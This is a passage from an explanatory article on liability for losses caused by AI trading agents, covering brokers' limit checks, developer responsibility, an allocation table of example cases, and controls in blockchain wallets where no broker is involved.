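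Brokers are better placed to install some of the checks. They handle every order, know what the account holds and can protect all their customers with one piece of code, such as the maximum-loss test that Wang and Saxena recommend. But a broker may not know what the customer told the agent, and an order for 20 shares looks the same whether the customer wanted 20 shares or none. If brokers had to pay for every misunderstood instruction, they would need to read those instructions and judge each trade, which would make them more like investment advisers. This is a good reason not to hold brokers liable for every mistake, but it does not excuse a broker that ignores a limit the customer set, because the broker can enforce that limit without knowing what the customer told the agent.

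The strongest argument for holding developers responsible is that they may be the only ones who can fix a fault that affects thousands of accounts at once. Foster and Sherman also object that AI companies have operated largely outside securities regulation while their systems make important investment decisions. But the company that trains a general-purpose model doesn't control the prompt, the data or the tools. In the DX tests, moving one sentence in the prompt changed the agents' reasoning even though the model stayed the same. It may also be unclear who the developer is. In Robinhood's own agent, OpenAI or Anthropic supplies the model and Robinhood supplies the tools around it. A company that sells an agent specifically for trading has a weaker defense than a company whose customer connected its general-purpose model to a broker.

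A reasonable compromise would be to assign each loss to whoever could most easily have prevented it. The table gives some invented cases.

| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The owner told the agent to put everything in one share | The customer |
| The broker accepted an order above the customer's own limit | The broker |
| An update made thousands of agents place duplicate orders | The company that released the update |
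| A thief used a key that the owner had left on a shared computer | The customer |
| The agent made a reasonable purchase and the price fell | Nobody, so the loss stays with the customer |

Losses often have several causes. A duplicate order might occur because the operating layer lost a record, the broker didn't check for repeats and the owner had turned off approvals. Dividing the loss then depends on evidence about each step, and rerunning the model may not help because it can give a different answer. In the employee test, Robinhood logged its own agent's prompts, outputs and actions. With an outside agent, the broker has the orders but not necessarily the prompt or reasoning behind them, so the owner should keep a copy of both outside the agent's computer.

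### When the agent trades without a broker

If an agent signs its own blockchain transactions, there may be no broker that has to check them first. The controls then have to be in the wallet or in the contract that holds the money, as they were in DX's vaults. If the owner and the contract's programmers leave out a limit on trade size, nobody else is obliged to add one. After a loss, the owner has no broker to complain to and no SIPC protection.

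US securities law was written for separate kinds of firm, such as brokers, exchanges and the clearing agencies that complete trades after the parties agree on them. Atkins said that a single blockchain program can now execute a trade, manage the collateral, run a strategy and settle the transaction within seconds. He wants the SEC to clarify when such software counts as a broker or an exchange, and how the laws on securities and investment advisers apply to crypto vaults. New rules could therefore affect companies that run agents in vaults for their users. The LexBlog lawyers expect the dispute over agents to resemble the one over whether programmers are liable for what people do with their blockchain software, which years of litigation did not definitively resolve.

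Even without a broker, a company may still be involved. With Circle's agent wallets, for example, the agent cannot sign a transaction alone, so one that breaks the owner's spending policy can be blocked. A regulator could require checks at the signing stage. If the agent holds the whole key, as in TON's wallets, no company has to approve the transaction, and the owner can lose everything in the wallet before anyone else can stop it.
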